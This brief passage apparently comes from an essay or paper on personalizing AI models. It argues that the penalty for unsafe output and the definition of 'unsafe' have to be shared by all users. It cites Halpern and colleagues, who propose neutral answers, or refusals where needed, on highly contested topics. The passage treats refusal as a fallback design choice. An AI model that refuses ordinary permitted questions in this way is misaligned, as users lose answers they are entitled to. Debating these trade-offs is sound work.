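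The size of that penalty and the definition of "unsafe" have to be the same for everyone, including people who never use the model. Users will disagree about both, and personal weights can't settle the disagreement without letting each user remove the limit. For highly contested topics, Halpern and colleagues suggest a neutral answer or, if necessary, a refusal, though they acknowledge that even an answer that seems neutral can be framed in a biased way.
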